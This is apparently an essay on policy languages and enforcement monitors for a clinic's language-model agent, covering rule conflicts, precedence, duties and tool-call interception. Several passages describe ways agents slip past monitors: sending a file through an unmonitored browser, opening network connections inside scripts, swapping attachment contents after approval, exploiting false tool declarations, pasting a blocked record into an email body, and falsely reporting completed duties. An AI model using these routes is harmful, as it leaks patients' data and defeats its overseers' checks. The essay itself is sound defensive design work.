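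Joshi and colleagues are right that Rego has no construct for duties, but they overstate the consequence when they write that an author has to create a separate rule to check whether, say, a logging event took place. A Rego policy can return any structured data, according to Open Policy Agent's introduction to the engine. The clinic's policy could return "allow" together with "register this disclosure within a day", and another program could then track the deadline. AgenticRei works in much the same way, since a component outside the policy language tracks its duties, but that component already exists, whereas a clinic using Rego would have to write one.

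Cedar is more limited because, according to Joshi and colleagues, it decides only whether to permit or deny. They find ODRL, a World Wide Web Consortium vocabulary for stating rights over digital content, closer to Rei because it includes duties, but ODRL doesn't specify how to enforce them.

A notation can link each duty to the permission that gives rise to it, though no notation can make an agent perform its duties. Someone who changes a permission can then see which duties depend on it.

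### Which rule wins

Joshi and colleagues criticise engines that settle conflicts by the order of evaluation or by "an ad hoc priority integer field". The second criticism applies to KAoS, whose policies have priority numbers. In AgenticRei, a policy author instead states that one named rule outranks another. This makes the reason for a verdict easier to find, and in principle a higher authority could control who may change the ranking, but Joshi and colleagues list a procedure for that as an open problem. The number of rankings also grows quickly. If ten permissions each overlapped with ten prohibitions, an author might need a hundred rankings, unless a general preference settled most cases. Earlier versions of Rei let an author declare such a preference, either for prohibitions over permissions or the reverse.

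Their description of Open Policy Agent, the engine that runs Rego, is wrong. They write that it resolves conflicts by the order in which it loads bundles, the packages in which it receives its policies. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* warns that there is no guaranteed loading order when policies come from several sources, and that conflicting bundles may put the engine into an error state. Order doesn't settle disagreements inside a policy either. If two rules with the same name both apply and give different values, the engine reports an error, as Styra's *eval_conflict_error* explains. (Styra is the company that created Open Policy Agent.)

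The policy's author is expected to resolve conflicts in Rego itself. Open Policy Agent's *Concepts* describes a company where each team writes rules that allow actions and a security group writes rules that deny them. A final policy allows an action only if the team's rules allow it and the security group's rules don't deny it. The clinic could write its own final policy, which makes a payment to an insurer an exception to the ban on disclosures. Anyone can read and review such a policy. However, Rego has no built-in way to rank rules, so each organisation has to invent one and may get it wrong.

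XACML offers a selection of combining methods, and policy writers can define more. Joshi and colleagues report that in Cedar a prohibition always overrides a permission. The clinic could still let its agent bill insurers, but it would have to write the exception into the prohibition. I think this is a reasonable trade-off for a small organisation, because every exception to a prohibition appears in the prohibition, and nobody can override it by adding a permission somewhere else.

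The languages also differ in what they report when no rule applies. An XACML engine can return "permit", "deny", "not applicable" or "indeterminate", which means that an error occurred. AgenticRei denies by default, whether a rule is missing or the engine has timed out. Denial is safe in both cases, but an administrator investigating a blocked payment would want to know which one occurred.

### Classes, readability and the choice of a language

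A Rego author, like a Cedar author, doesn't have to list every concrete type of record. Rego's graph.reachable function follows links through a hierarchy, and Open Policy Agent demonstrates it on a hierarchy of access permissions. The clinic could store its subclass links as data and forbid sending anything below "protected health information". Styra notes that this works at any depth but can be slow on large sets of relationships. A few dozen classes would cause no trouble, but all of SNOMED CT might be slow. Unlike an OWL reasoner, Rego can't infer from a class's definition that a record belongs to that class.

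Readability deserves more weight than it usually gets in these comparisons, because precise semantics are of limited use if policy writers can't see what they have written. García Clemente and colleagues conclude that people can read the older policy languages directly, but need specialised tools for the ones based on ontologies. The payments policy supports this conclusion. It uses fourteen separately named objects to express four rules and two rankings, and a reader has to keep most of them in mind to notice that no rule permits small payments.

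De Coi and Olmedilla advise users who care most about compatibility to choose a language designed as a standard, and those who need advanced features to choose one from research. For the clinic, I would follow the hybrid approach of Toninelli and colleagues, with newer tools. An OWL reasoner would classify records and recipients, and rules in Rego would use the resulting classes to determine what the agent may do. The clinic could then draw inferences from definitions, express conditions such as "its own team", and have rules that a careful administrator can read. It would also have to keep the ontology and the rules consistent. If somebody renamed a class in the ontology but not in a Rego prohibition that refers to it, the prohibition would silently stop matching.

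## Finding conflicts between rules before they take effect

Several people write a clinic's rules, and they rarely read one another's. For example, a privacy officer might forbid disclosures, and a year later the head of billing might permit a new billing agent to write to insurers. The rules conflict as soon as the agent emails a claim with medical notes attached. An administrator who compared the classes of action the two rules cover would have found the conflict on the day the head of billing wrote the permission.

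Finding conflicts early also matters when the agent is a language model, because once both rules are in the prompt, the user depends on the model to notice the contradiction and mention it. In tests reported in *ConInstruct* (2025), language models were often good at detecting contradictory instructions, but most of their responses did not mention the contradiction. A user would not have known that the model had followed one instruction at the expense of another.

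### Testing whether two rules overlap

Two rules conflict when one prohibits some possible action that the other permits or requires. Lupu and Sloman, in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, give the example of a duty to do something that another policy forbids. Language-model agents can face the same problem. In an example from *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a user tells an agent never to email external clients after five o'clock, while a customer-service procedure requires immediate replies to urgent tickets at any hour. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) uses the principle that an agent may do whatever it must do, so a single test finds prohibitions that conflict with either a permission or a duty.

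The clinic's new permission covers this class:

InsurerLetter ≡ SendEmail ⊓ ∃performedBy.BillingAgent ⊓ ∃hasDestination.Insurer

The prohibition covers Disclosure, the class of emails from the clinic's agents that carry protected health information to at least one external party. An email in both classes has to meet both sets of conditions. But the ontology states that the billing agent is one of the clinic's agents and that insurers are external parties, so any letter to an insurer already meets every condition of the prohibition except the one about its contents:

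InsurerLetter ⊓ Disclosure ≡ InsurerLetter ⊓ ∃carries.ProtectedHealthInformation

The reasoner then checks whether this class is *satisfiable*, meaning that the ontology allows it to have at least one member. The class is satisfiable because nothing in the ontology prevents the billing agent from emailing file 4471 to an insurer. The rules therefore conflict, even if nobody has sent such an email yet.

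A checker that looked only for subsumption between the two classes would miss this conflict. Tonti and colleagues illustrate conflict detection by asking whether any prohibition denies the same action or a subclass of it. Here neither class contains the other, since a letter about an insurer's fees is not a disclosure and a disclosure to a drug company is not a letter to an insurer. A reasoner can still find the overlap by testing whether one class is subsumed by the complement of the other. If it is not, the classes overlap. Bonatti (2011), in *Semantic web policy languages*, notes that the tests for subsumption and satisfiability reduce to each other in sufficiently rich description logics. According to Uszok and colleagues, KAoS looks for disjoint classes as well as subclasses.

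Testing for satisfiability also works better when the ontology is incomplete. If nobody had stated that insurers are external parties, the test would still report a possible conflict, because the same email can go to both an insurer and an external party. The test's errors are mostly false alarms. For example, the clinic permits its agent to send internal emails, which go only to internal parties and so should not count as disclosures. But the reasoner will report an overlap between internal emails and disclosures until somebody states that no party is both internal and external, which people may leave out because it seems obvious.

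A checker can distinguish known overlaps from those it can't rule out. In *Denotational Semantics for ODRL*, Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues (2026) propose a test with three verdicts. In their hypothetical example, the Bavarian State Library offers its German-language manuscripts for non-commercial use in Europe, and a French archive requests access from France, in French, for scientific research. The request meets the location condition but not the language condition. The verdict on purpose is "unknown" because the vocabulary classifies scientific research under research and development without stating whether that is commercial.

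Mustafa and colleagues say that two conditions "conflict" when nothing can satisfy both. Between a permission and a prohibition, that result would be harmless, because the two rules would never apply to the same case. Their printed formula also does not match their example. It compares lists of known members, and scientific research is not on the list of non-commercial purposes, so the formula gives "conflict" where they report "unknown". If the clinic used this formula to compare its own rules, it would treat a missing link as proof that two rules never apply to the same case, and would overlook real clashes.

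It makes sense to test each rule alone before comparing pairs, since a rule whose class can't have any members has no effect. Mustafa and colleagues mention a policy that requires a purpose to be both commercial and academic because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". *NOMOS* (2026) describes a related fault in a system that turns written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls. Nine conditions, eight in rules for an airline and one in rules for a retailer, depended on information that the tool they applied to never receives. They would have blocked the tool permanently, so the system dropped them.

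### Repairing the clinic's rules

Once the administrator knows about the overlap, they can repair it by ranking the permission higher, ranking the prohibition higher, or narrowing the permission to exclude disclosures. KAoS can narrow a policy itself by computing the difference between two action classes and generating a new policy from the result. Its developers call this *harmonisation*. The table shows how each repair would affect four emails to an insurer if the default is to deny. The last row adds a separate permission for claims.

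| Repair | A letter marked as free of patient information | File 4471, in support of a claim | The same file and claim, copied to a drug company | File 5120, a scanned note that nobody has classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission ranks higher | Sent | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| Prohibition ranks higher | Sent | Blocked | Blocked | Sent |
| Permission excludes disclosures | Sent | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
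| Permission excludes disclosures, and a top-ranking permission covers claims | Sent | Sent | Blocked | Blocked |

Ranking the permission higher lets the clinic bill its insurers, but the agent could then send any record to anyone by copying in an insurer. InsurerLetter requires at least one insurer among the recipients but doesn't restrict the others.

Ranking the prohibition higher has the same effect as excluding disclosures from the permission, as long as the system has a complete description of what each email contains. The two options differ for file 5120, which the decision point can prove neither protected nor unprotected. If the prohibition ranks higher, only the permission applies and the note goes out. If the permission excludes disclosures, neither rule applies and the default rule blocks the note. Under the second option, the clinic has the extra work of fully describing the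 contents of a letter to an insurer, but it no longer leaks information it has failed to classify.

Neither repair lets the clinic send a claim. Harmonisation removes the contradiction, but the program has no information about which emails the clinic needs to send. Somebody has to add a permission for claims, limited to emails that go only to insurers and match an open claim in the billing system. This permission deliberately overlaps the prohibition, so it has to be ranked above it.

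Automatic repairs can also prevent an agent from completing legitimate tasks. In one set of tests built around the chat program Slack, the checker in *NOMOS* redirected a single rule. Successful attacks then fell from 15 of 105 cases to none, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### Choosing an order of precedence

KAoS originally ranked policies only by numbers that users assigned. Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari report in *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems* that people had difficulty choosing meaningful numbers, especially when they combined policies from several sources. If the privacy officer numbers rules from 1 to 10 and the billing department numbers them from 1 to 100, most of the billing rules will win only because that department used a larger scale. KAoS's developers therefore let administrators rank policies by the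 kinds of reasons people give for preferring one rule to another.

One such reason is who wrote the rule. The clinic could give the privacy officer's rules precedence over everyone else's, which would settle the dispute with billing. But a careless permission from the privacy officer would then override a careful prohibition from the head of the laboratory.

Giving newer rules precedence works when an administrator is correcting an earlier mistake, but the head of billing, who wrote a rule after the privacy officer did, was not correcting anything. KAoS policies also carry a time stamp of their last update. If the system ranks rules by this stamp, fixing a spelling mistake in an old permission may give it precedence over a newer ban.

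Under ranking by specificity, a rule about a narrow class overrides a rule about a broader one, so a policy on writing to one directory overrides a policy on the whole disk. This works only if one class contains the other, and in the clinic's case neither does. *Optimizing the computation of overriding* (2015) gives the example of project coordinators who belong to both the administrative and the research staff. By default, administrative staff may sign payments and research staff may not. Most logics that allow such defaults draw no conclusion about whether the coordinators may sign, and do not report the conflict.

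Giving priority to specific rules also lets anyone who can write narrow permissions make exceptions to broad bans. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, limits this by dividing rules into layers. It applies certain safety checks before any ordinary rule and treats restrictions on a particular task separately so that a broader permission can't override them.

A *meta-policy* is a rule about which rules take precedence, such as Rei's general preference for permissions or for prohibitions. The W3C (2016) draft of ODRL, the vocabulary for digital rights, has three settings: permissions win, prohibitions win, or a conflict makes the policy invalid. If permissions always win, one overly broad permission can override every prohibition in the clinic. Letting prohibitions always win, as Cedar does, means writing every exception into the prohibition itself. The draft's default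 is to make the policy invalid, which is inconvenient but forces someone to resolve the conflict. Meta-policies can also conflict with each other. According to a note in the draft, it is not yet settled what happens when one policy favors permissions and another favors prohibitions.

*Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies* raises a more basic objection to all these orderings. People rarely intend to both permit and forbid the same action, so a conflict probably indicates a mistake, and an overriding rule hides it from the person who made it. The objection holds for rankings that settle conflicts automatically. But the clinic does want an exception to its ban on disclosures, and a ranking is a reasonable way to express one. The checker should therefore report every overlap, including those a general ranking would settle, and record when somebody has approved the result.

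### How much computation the checks need

If the clinic had 200 permissions and 100 prohibitions, the checker would have to test 20,000 pairs, which would take a little over three minutes at a hundredth of a second each. Testing pairs is enough because any action that is both permitted and forbidden falls under at least one permission and one prohibition.

The clinic would seldom have to repeat the whole run. A new prohibition needs testing only against the 200 permissions. Adding a statement to the ontology does not require retesting pairs that the reasoner has already found to be disjoint, because in OWL an extra statement can rule out possible actions but never add any. Those pairs can conflict only if somebody removes or rewrites a statement, or changes one of the rules.

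KAoS was fast enough for practical use two decades ago. Uszok and colleagues report that in a military research programme with more than a thousand agents and hundreds of policies, it could accept a policy change, resolve the conflicts and distribute the result within a few seconds. *NOMOS* describes a check that takes milliseconds because it compares sets of names and does no logical reasoning, so it can't infer that an insurer is an external party.

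These results don't guarantee that every check will be quick. Bonatti gives worst-case timings for a related task, checking whether one set of rules permits only what another permits. The timings are for logic-programming rules, not OWL classes. With ten conditions in each rule, the comparison took 1.4 seconds for 100 rules and 5.6 seconds for 200, so doubling the number of rules roughly quadrupled the time. With fifty conditions in each of 250 rules, it took more than seven minutes, which would be acceptable for an overnight check but too long if an administrator were waiting for the result.

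Building exceptions into the ontology makes the reasoning much harder. Ordinary description logic cannot state that staff may normally do something unless a more specific rule overrides the permission. Bonatti reports that in some extensions that allow such defaults, the worst-case reasoning time grows as a triple exponential. According to *Optimizing the computation of overriding*, real applications hardly ever contain the tangled networks of conflicting defaults found in artificial examples, so the worst case may matter less in practice. KAoS avoids the problem by keeping priorities outside the logic.

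### Conflicts that depend on the situation

Some conflicts depend on facts that the checker doesn't have in advance. Suppose one rule lets the clinic's agent email draft letters to its own team, and another forbids it to email contractors. These rules conflict only if a contractor is on the team when the agent sends a draft. Toninelli and colleagues explain that Rei can detect conflicts only for a particular situation, because its engine needs values for the variables in its rules. KAoS can compare classes beforehand, but not reliably when a rule uses role-value maps, as the team rule does.

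Bonatti warned in 2011 that role-value maps might stop access control from terminating or let unauthorised requests through, and objected that KAoS's developers had not specified a solution. The warning matters less for individual emails, where KAoS can compare the actual values. To compare rules in advance, the checker could ignore the role-value maps and test only the conditions that OWL can express. Removing a condition can only enlarge a class, so this would miss no overlaps but would raise more false alarms. For the team rule, the checker would test whether the agent could email a contractor at all, and it would report a conflict even if no team ever included one.

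An administrator can also describe a situation and test the rules in it. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (2023) does this for one state of the world and one action at a time, and ranks the problems it finds by urgency. A problem is more urgent if the agent has to break a rule whatever it does than if it has permission to do something but also a duty not to do it. The results hold only for the states the administrator describes.

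Two permissions can also conflict, and a test that only compares rules of opposite kinds will miss this. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a manager whom one policy permits to sign cheques and another permits to approve payments. Each permission is harmless alone, but together they violate the principle that no one should control both steps. To detect the conflict, the checker must have that principle as an additional rule and must consider more than one action.

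*MANTRA* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for tool-using agents, shows how a program can search whole sequences of actions. The program translates the requirements, such as checking the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker, into logical constraints on a fixed number of steps, and does the same for a model of what each tool needs and changes. A solver then searches for a sequence that exposes a conflict between the two. If the solver finds none, this shows only that no conflict arises within that number of steps.

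A set of duties can conflict even when every pair is compatible. Suppose the agent has three reports to finish in an eight-hour day, and each needs the clinic's records server for four hours. The agent can finish any two of them, but not all three. To detect this conflict, a checker needs data on how long each task takes and what else is using the server, which the action classes don't include. Bradshaw and colleagues describe conflicts over limited resources as an area of continuing research, with preliminary work on network capacity.

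### Duties that arise after a breach

Rules for what to do after a breach have troubled logicians since 1963, when the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* presents it as four sentences about a man called Jones. Write O for "it ought to be that", g for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "he tells them he is coming":

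1. Jones ought to go: O(g)
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(g → t)
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O(¬t)
4. He doesn't go: ¬g

Sentences 1 and 2 imply O(t), that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, while sentences 3 and 4 imply O(¬t), that he ought not to tell them. Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of duties, does not allow both, even though the sentences describe an ordinary lapse and seem consistent.

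The clinic could easily write rules of the same form. Its agent must keep file 4471 from outsiders. It ought to be that if the agent keeps the file private, it sends the patient no notice of a breach. If the agent discloses the file, it must send a notice. If the agent does disclose the file, a checker based on standard deontic logic would conclude that it both must send the notice and must not send it.

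The contradiction depends on deriving duties both from what ought to happen (*deontic detachment*), as when Jones's duty to go produces a duty to tell, and from what does happen (*factual detachment*). KAoS's triggers use factual detachment, since a duty begins when an event occurs. If the clinic writes both rules about notices with triggers, the duty not to send a notice arises only if the file stays private, so the contradiction disappears.

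Factual detachment has its own difficulty, which the Stanford entry illustrates with the rule that if Doe kills his mother, he must kill her gently. If Doe is going to kill her, the rule seems to give him a duty to kill her gently, though he should not kill her at all. A clinic might similarly require its agent to encrypt any health record it sends to an outsider, even when it should not send the record. If the clinic wrote this as a duty to send the record encrypted, the conflict test would report a conflict, because every encrypted disclosure is still a disclosure and therefore forbidden. The clinic could avoid this by prohibiting the agent from sending records unencrypted, which creates no duty to send them.

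Philosophers have proposed many solutions to the contrary-to-duty paradox. One is to distinguish the times at which duties apply, which works fairly well when the remedy comes after the breach, as a notice to the patient does. It does not help when the duties apply at the same time, as in a neighbourhood where there ought to be no dogs, no warning signs if there are no dogs, and warning signs if there are dogs. Another solution separates ideal duties from actual ones, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* objects that this leaves it unclear which should guide action. Thomason argues that the puzzle has no single solution because it combines several problems.

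The clinic can manage without a general solution if each remedy is a separate action with its own trigger, but it has to choose the trigger carefully. A blocked email creates no duties in KAoS, which is harmless here because nothing has leaked. A notice is necessary when a disclosure has got past the enforcement point. In that case the decision point never received a description of the email, so some other event has to trigger the duty, such as a complaint from the patient or an entry in the mail server's log.

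## Intercepting actions and reaching a verdict

A clerk asks the clinic's agent to email file 4471 to an insurer in support of a claim. The language model behind the agent can't send email itself. It writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text for another program to carry out:

```
send_email(
    to = ["claims@northshore.example"],
    subject = "Claim 2208",
    attachments = ["4471.pdf"]
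)
```

Before this call reaches the mail server, the enforcement point has to intercept it, describe it in the ontology's terms, obtain a verdict and act on it. The clinic's rules guarantee nothing unless every relevant action passes through the enforcement point before it takes effect (*complete mediation*) and the decision point receives a true description of the action.

### Catching the call

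Complete mediation is easiest to arrange when one program both checks the tool calls and runs them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of AgentDojo's test harness, which executes every call itself and can check each one first. Mediation is incomplete if the agent also has a browser that nobody monitors. The clinic's agent could then log in to a webmail account and send file 4471 from there.

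The monitor also has to decide one request at a time. Agents sometimes issue several calls together, and the first may change facts that the second depends on. Suppose a treasury officer's approval covers one payment and the agent submits two at once. If the monitor judges both before recording that the first has used up the approval, it will allow both.

*Kairos* (2026) points out another weakness of placing the monitor where the agent calls its tools. The monitor detects only the actions that the agent declares, so if the agent runs a script that opens a network connection, the monitor detects the script call but not the connection. *Kairos* instead puts the monitor on the host machine, where it examines everything that passes into or out of the agent's isolated environment. This monitor would detect the connection but would probably have more trouble identifying its purpose, because network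 traffic isn't labelled with a tool's name and arguments.

A call that isn't intercepted doesn't appear in the decision point's records. To find one, the clinic has to compare those records with the mail server's log. Any email in the log without a matching decision bypassed the check.

### One rule, several enforcement points

The clinic prohibits disclosures in a single statement, but a disclosure takes a different form on each system. An email has a list of addresses, while a chat message goes to everyone in a channel. The agent can also disclose file 4471 without sending anything, by giving the insurer access to a shared folder that already contains it. The code that intercepts email has no access to the folder's permissions and couldn't interpret them if it did. A rule therefore needs an enforcement point for each class of action it covers, on each platform where the agent can perform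 that action.

Enforcers in KAoS can work in very different ways and are not always interchangeable. To control access to shared computers, Uszok and colleagues had the enforcer write a client's permitted actions into a certificate, which the client presented to the machine it was trying to use. In the rescue scenario, the enforcer intercepted messages from a service directory and removed the Gaoan helicopters from the search results. The researchers were also developing a general enforcer for web services and tools to generate enforcement code automatically.

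Language-model agents have made interception more uniform. Many now call their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for registering tools and exchanging data with them, so one gateway can intercept all of these calls. Someone still has to specify what each tool does and which of its arguments holds the recipient.

If the clinic has no enforcement point for shared folders, its prohibition still appears among the policies in force and looks the same as one that works. The only sign of the problem is that months of records contain no decisions about shared folders, although staff know the agent uses them every day.

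### Describing the call in the ontology's terms

The tool call is a few strings, but the decision point needs facts such as "this email contains a pediatric oncology record". The enforcement point has to get those facts from a source other than the agent.

| Fact about the email | Where to find it | If the fact is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The billing agent is sending it | The account under which the agent runs | Agents that share an account also share its permissions |
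| Its only recipient is an insurer | The clinic's directory of organisations | An insurer's new address blocks a lawful claim |
| It carries a pediatric oncology record | The records system's entry for file 4471 | A copy saved under another name escapes the prohibition |
| It matches an open claim | The billing system | A claim entered late blocks the email |

Mistakes that block lawful email are found quickly because somebody complains. If the prohibition fails to cover a copy of file 4471, the mistake may go unnoticed for a long time, particularly if another rule permits the agent to send ordinary files.

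AgenticRei, a system built by Joshi and colleagues, intercepts a call after the agent's software has checked that its arguments have the right format. It then reduces the call to a subject, an action and a resource. For the clinic, these would be the billing agent, sending and file 4471. The recipient is missing, so a clinic would have to attach it as an additional fact, as AgenticRei can already do with details such as the resource's type. AgenticRei also checks credentials and discards any that fail before they reach the policy engine. In the prototype, this check only looks for the issuer's name on a list and does not verify a signature, so a forged credential with a listed name would pass.

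In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of translation goes wrong. They replayed recorded AgentDojo runs against five general rules, one of which requires approval before a payment. A program assigned each tool to a class of action using keywords in its name. It chose exactly the right class for 47 of 54 hand-labelled tool names.

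Errors can have trivial causes. The keyword "ack", meant to recognise approvals, matched unrelated tools for Slack because the name contains those letters. The program also mistook some tools that only read data for approvals or payments. Correcting these two faults, without changing the rules, raised the share of successful attacks that triggered a rule from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs that did so from 31.7% to 29.3%. Kekatos and colleagues then tried four ways of assigning tools to classes, and the share of harmless runs that triggered a rule ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. An administrator who saw that many false alarms might well rewrite correct rules.

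A tool's declaration can also be false. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a monitor whose core has machine-checked proofs written in Lean. When they registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it actually had, the monitor admitted an undeclared deletion. The proofs were sound, but they covered only the monitor's reasoning from the declaration, which was wrong. In the clinic, the same thing would happen if the declaration for a "save report" tool omitted that it also emails a copy to the regional office.

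### From facts to a verdict

The decision point first classifies the email by adding whatever the ontology implies to the facts in the table. As before, the subclass links place the email in the class Disclosure. It also belongs to the class of claims, because its only recipient is an insurer and it matches an open claim.

Next, the decision point selects the rules whose classes include the email. Under the last repair described earlier, these are the prohibition on disclosures and the permission for claims. The permission ranks higher, so the verdict is to allow the email. The decision point looks for duties only after reaching this verdict. It finds the duty to register the disclosure, but the dispensation for payments cancels that duty.

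A correct verdict can mask a gap in the ontology. Suppose the agent tries to send file 4471 to a drug company, and nobody has recorded that drug companies are external parties. The prohibition doesn't match, but no permission matches either, so the default rule blocks the email. AgenticRei returns one verdict when a rule prohibits an action and a different one when no rule permits it. An administrator who expected the email to be prohibited, but sees that it was blocked only because no rule permitted it, can repair the ontology before somebody writes a broad permission that allows the email.

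For each decision, AgenticRei records the rule that matched, the time taken and the issuers of any credentials. It also stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the policy files that identifies the version of the rules in force. The record contains the names of attributes but not their values, so an investigator could learn which rule released an email, but not always why the rule applied. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing the reason would require keeping the full description of each request. In a clinic, such a log could contain patients' details and so need protection itself.

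### Doing the reasoning in advance

Reasoning over a large ontology can be slow, and an agent may make hundreds of calls a day, so both KAoS and AgenticRei do most of this reasoning before any call arrives.

When an administrator adds a policy to KAoS, the system keeps one version in OWL for analysis and gives guards another in what Uszok and colleagues call "a simple and efficient representation". Each guard receives the policies that apply to the agents and services registered through it. In 2004 Uszok and colleagues reported that an enforcer got an answer to its query in less than a millisecond on average.

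AgenticRei's engine, RDFox, stores all the subclass links when it loads the ontology, so when a request about file 4471 arrives, it only has to look for a stored pattern. Joshi and colleagues report that a complete check took under 10 milliseconds. The engine's queries took less than 1 millisecond, and the rest of the time was spent passing messages between two programs on the same machine. The total time is therefore not evidence that reasoning has become slower since 2004.

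A language model usually takes far longer than this to generate a call, so the clerk would not notice the delay. But these figures cover only the time the policy engine takes to return a verdict. Searching the billing system for a claim, or working out what a scanned note contains, adds more time and would probably account for most of the delay on many calls.

The engine can't do all its reasoning in advance. It can store the link between oncology records and protected information, but the fact that a particular email will carry file 4471 to an insurer is available only when the call arrives, so the engine has to combine the two then. Stored conclusions can also become out of date. For example, a guard that lost its connection might keep applying the old rules after an administrator changed them. AgenticRei's fingerprint would reveal this afterwards, because the guard's decisions would carry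 the fingerprint of the old version.

### Carrying out the verdict

A correct verdict can still have the wrong effect if the call changes after it passes the check but before it runs. For example, an agent might attach a file from a working folder, get approval from the decision point, and then replace the file's contents before the mail tool opens it. The tool would then send contents that the decision point never checked.

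Agenra stores each result under an identifier and never alters it. The agent refers to the identifier and the monitor retrieves the stored value, so the agent can't submit a private report while claiming to use the public summary. If a person must approve a call, the approval covers only that exact call and becomes invalid if the agent later edits the summary. Shivakumar and colleagues still have to trust that the ordinary program code around the core runs exactly the operation and arguments that the core checked.

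They also have to trust that a refusal stops the tool call. Many agent frameworks let a developer add a check that runs before each call. If the framework ignores a refusal from this check, the decision log will show an email as blocked even though it was sent. Comparing the decision log with the mail server's log, which reveals missed calls, would also reveal this fault.

The agent also has to learn of the refusal. Otherwise, according to *Kairos*, it continues as if the action had taken effect. Here, it would tell the clerk that the claim is on its way to the insurer. AgenticRei returns a structured message reporting the violation, which helps an honest agent correct its request but can also help an agent under an attacker's influence. If the refusal explains that the attachment is a health record, such an agent may paste the record's text into the body of the email instead.

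Some systems can hold an action instead of deciding at once. *Kairos* distinguishes changes to stored data, which a system can prepare without making final, from effects on other people, which nobody can undo. The clinic could hold an unusual email until a staff member looks at it. But if the agent needs a reply to continue, its work stops in the meantime.

### When the check itself fails

The decision point will eventually crash or take too long to answer. AgenticRei denies actions by default, which keeps records private when this happens, but an outage in this one component also stops all of the agent's work, including urgent messages to the hospital.

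Denial can do harm when it interrupts a task halfway. If the decision point fails after the agent has cancelled a patient's appointment but before the agent has booked the new one, the patient has no appointment. The clinic can reduce this risk by having the agent book first and cancel second, or by giving it a single tool that does both.

Failures after the verdict are harder to handle. The enforcement point may release an email and then receive an error from the mail server. Nobody then knows whether the email went out. Agenra still counts the attempt, so if the policy allows one email, the agent can't try again. The insurer will never receive two copies, but it may receive none, and a person has to find out whether the email arrived.

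### Recording a duty and getting it done

A monitor that can only release or refuse an action has to decide when the agent proposes it. *Kairos* explains that such a monitor can therefore enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation is visible in the events up to that moment. It can enforce "Do not send this file" but not "File a report within fifteen days of a payment", because the deadline for the report has not passed when the agent proposes the payment.

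Joshi and colleagues separate issuing a duty from fulfilling it. AgenticRei registers the duty and adds its text to the result of the permitted action, where the language model will read it. At this point the duty is much like an instruction in a prompt. The system raises its alarm only after the clinic has missed the deadline.

To raise a useful alarm, the system needs a definition of what counts as performing the duty. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) sets out a fuller record, which contains the responsible party, the event that started the duty, the deadline, the accepted ways of discharging it and any exceptions. Suppose the clinic permits its agent to report certain infections to the health department, and no dispensation covers the register entry. The duty is pending until the entry appears and then counts as discharged, but a later event can reverse this. If the agent overwrites the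 entry before the deadline, the register is incomplete again, and a system that had stopped tracking the duty would not detect the change. The agent may postpone a duty only if the policy allows it, and the postponement must name a responsible party, a condition and a later deadline.

Evidence from the agent itself is weak, since a language model can generate a false report that it has notified someone. Joshi and colleagues propose that the recipient issue a signed receipt, which the system would store with the duty. For a currency transaction report, the receipt would come from FinCEN. Such a receipt would be convincing evidence, but the method works only if the recipient is willing and able to issue receipts in the right form.

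The clinic can often avoid relying on the agent. KAoS enforcers can perform some duties by calling another service, for example to log a transaction. KAoS can also add a duty to a plan before anyone carries it out. In the rescue scenario, it found a policy that required notifying the coalition commander once the pilot was safe, and added the notification to the plan. Both methods suit duties that a program can complete from the facts it already has, such as making an entry in the disclosure register, but not duties like writing an explanation to a patient.

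Another way is to reverse the order, so that the agent may send the infection report only after the register contains an entry for it. The duty then becomes a condition on a permission, which an enforcement point can enforce if the rule can refer to earlier events. If the email later fails, the register will contain a disclosure that never happened, and somebody will have to correct it.

### Building the ontology into the tools

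The checks described so far run between the agent and its tools. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) puts them inside the tools. The paper's agent reads chemistry papers and enters the steps of each synthesis into a database. A language model first turns the ontology into a set of tools, and the agent can create or change entries only through these tools. For instance, the tool for recording a temperature checks the number and the unit before it stores anything. If the input is invalid, the tool returns an error that explains the problem, and the agent tries again.

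The generated tools enforce only the ontology's formal statements, such as which classes a relation may connect. Guidance in the ontology's comments goes into prompts and tool descriptions, where the agent may ignore it.

On 30 papers, 84% of the items the agent entered were correct, and it found 81% of those it should have. When Zhou and colleagues switched off the error messages and checks for synthesis steps, the agent recorded fewer complete steps. Explaining errors evidently helps an agent that is trying to do the task. But roughly one entry in six was wrong, even though the agent could make entries only through the tools. A tool can check that a temperature has a proper unit, but not that the chemists used that temperature.

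The experiment concerned the form of data rather than permission to act, and it involved no attacker trying to mislead the agent. The clinic could still use the idea by replacing the agent's general email tool with a "send claim" tool that accepts only a claim number and finds the file and the insurer in the billing system. The agent would no longer name the recipient, so it could not name the wrong one by mistake or because an attacker persuaded it to. This protection would be lost if the agent also kept the general email tool.

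Moving rules into tools gives up some of the flexibility that led people to separate rules from code. When a rule changes, the clinic has to regenerate the tools and check that the new code enforces the rule, since a language model wrote that code. Zhou and colleagues tested one ontology in one field, and did not try changing the ontology and rerunning the process.

### A language model as the judge

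Google has kept the enforcement point but replaced the formal rules with ones written in ordinary English, which are not translated into a formal language. These semantic governance policies were still in preview in November 2026. One example in Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* forbids automated processing of refund requests for more than $75. A gateway intercepts each response from the agent's model and passes any proposed tool call to a second language model, which acts as the decision point. The second model receives the rules, the user's request, the conversation so far and the list of available tools. It then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

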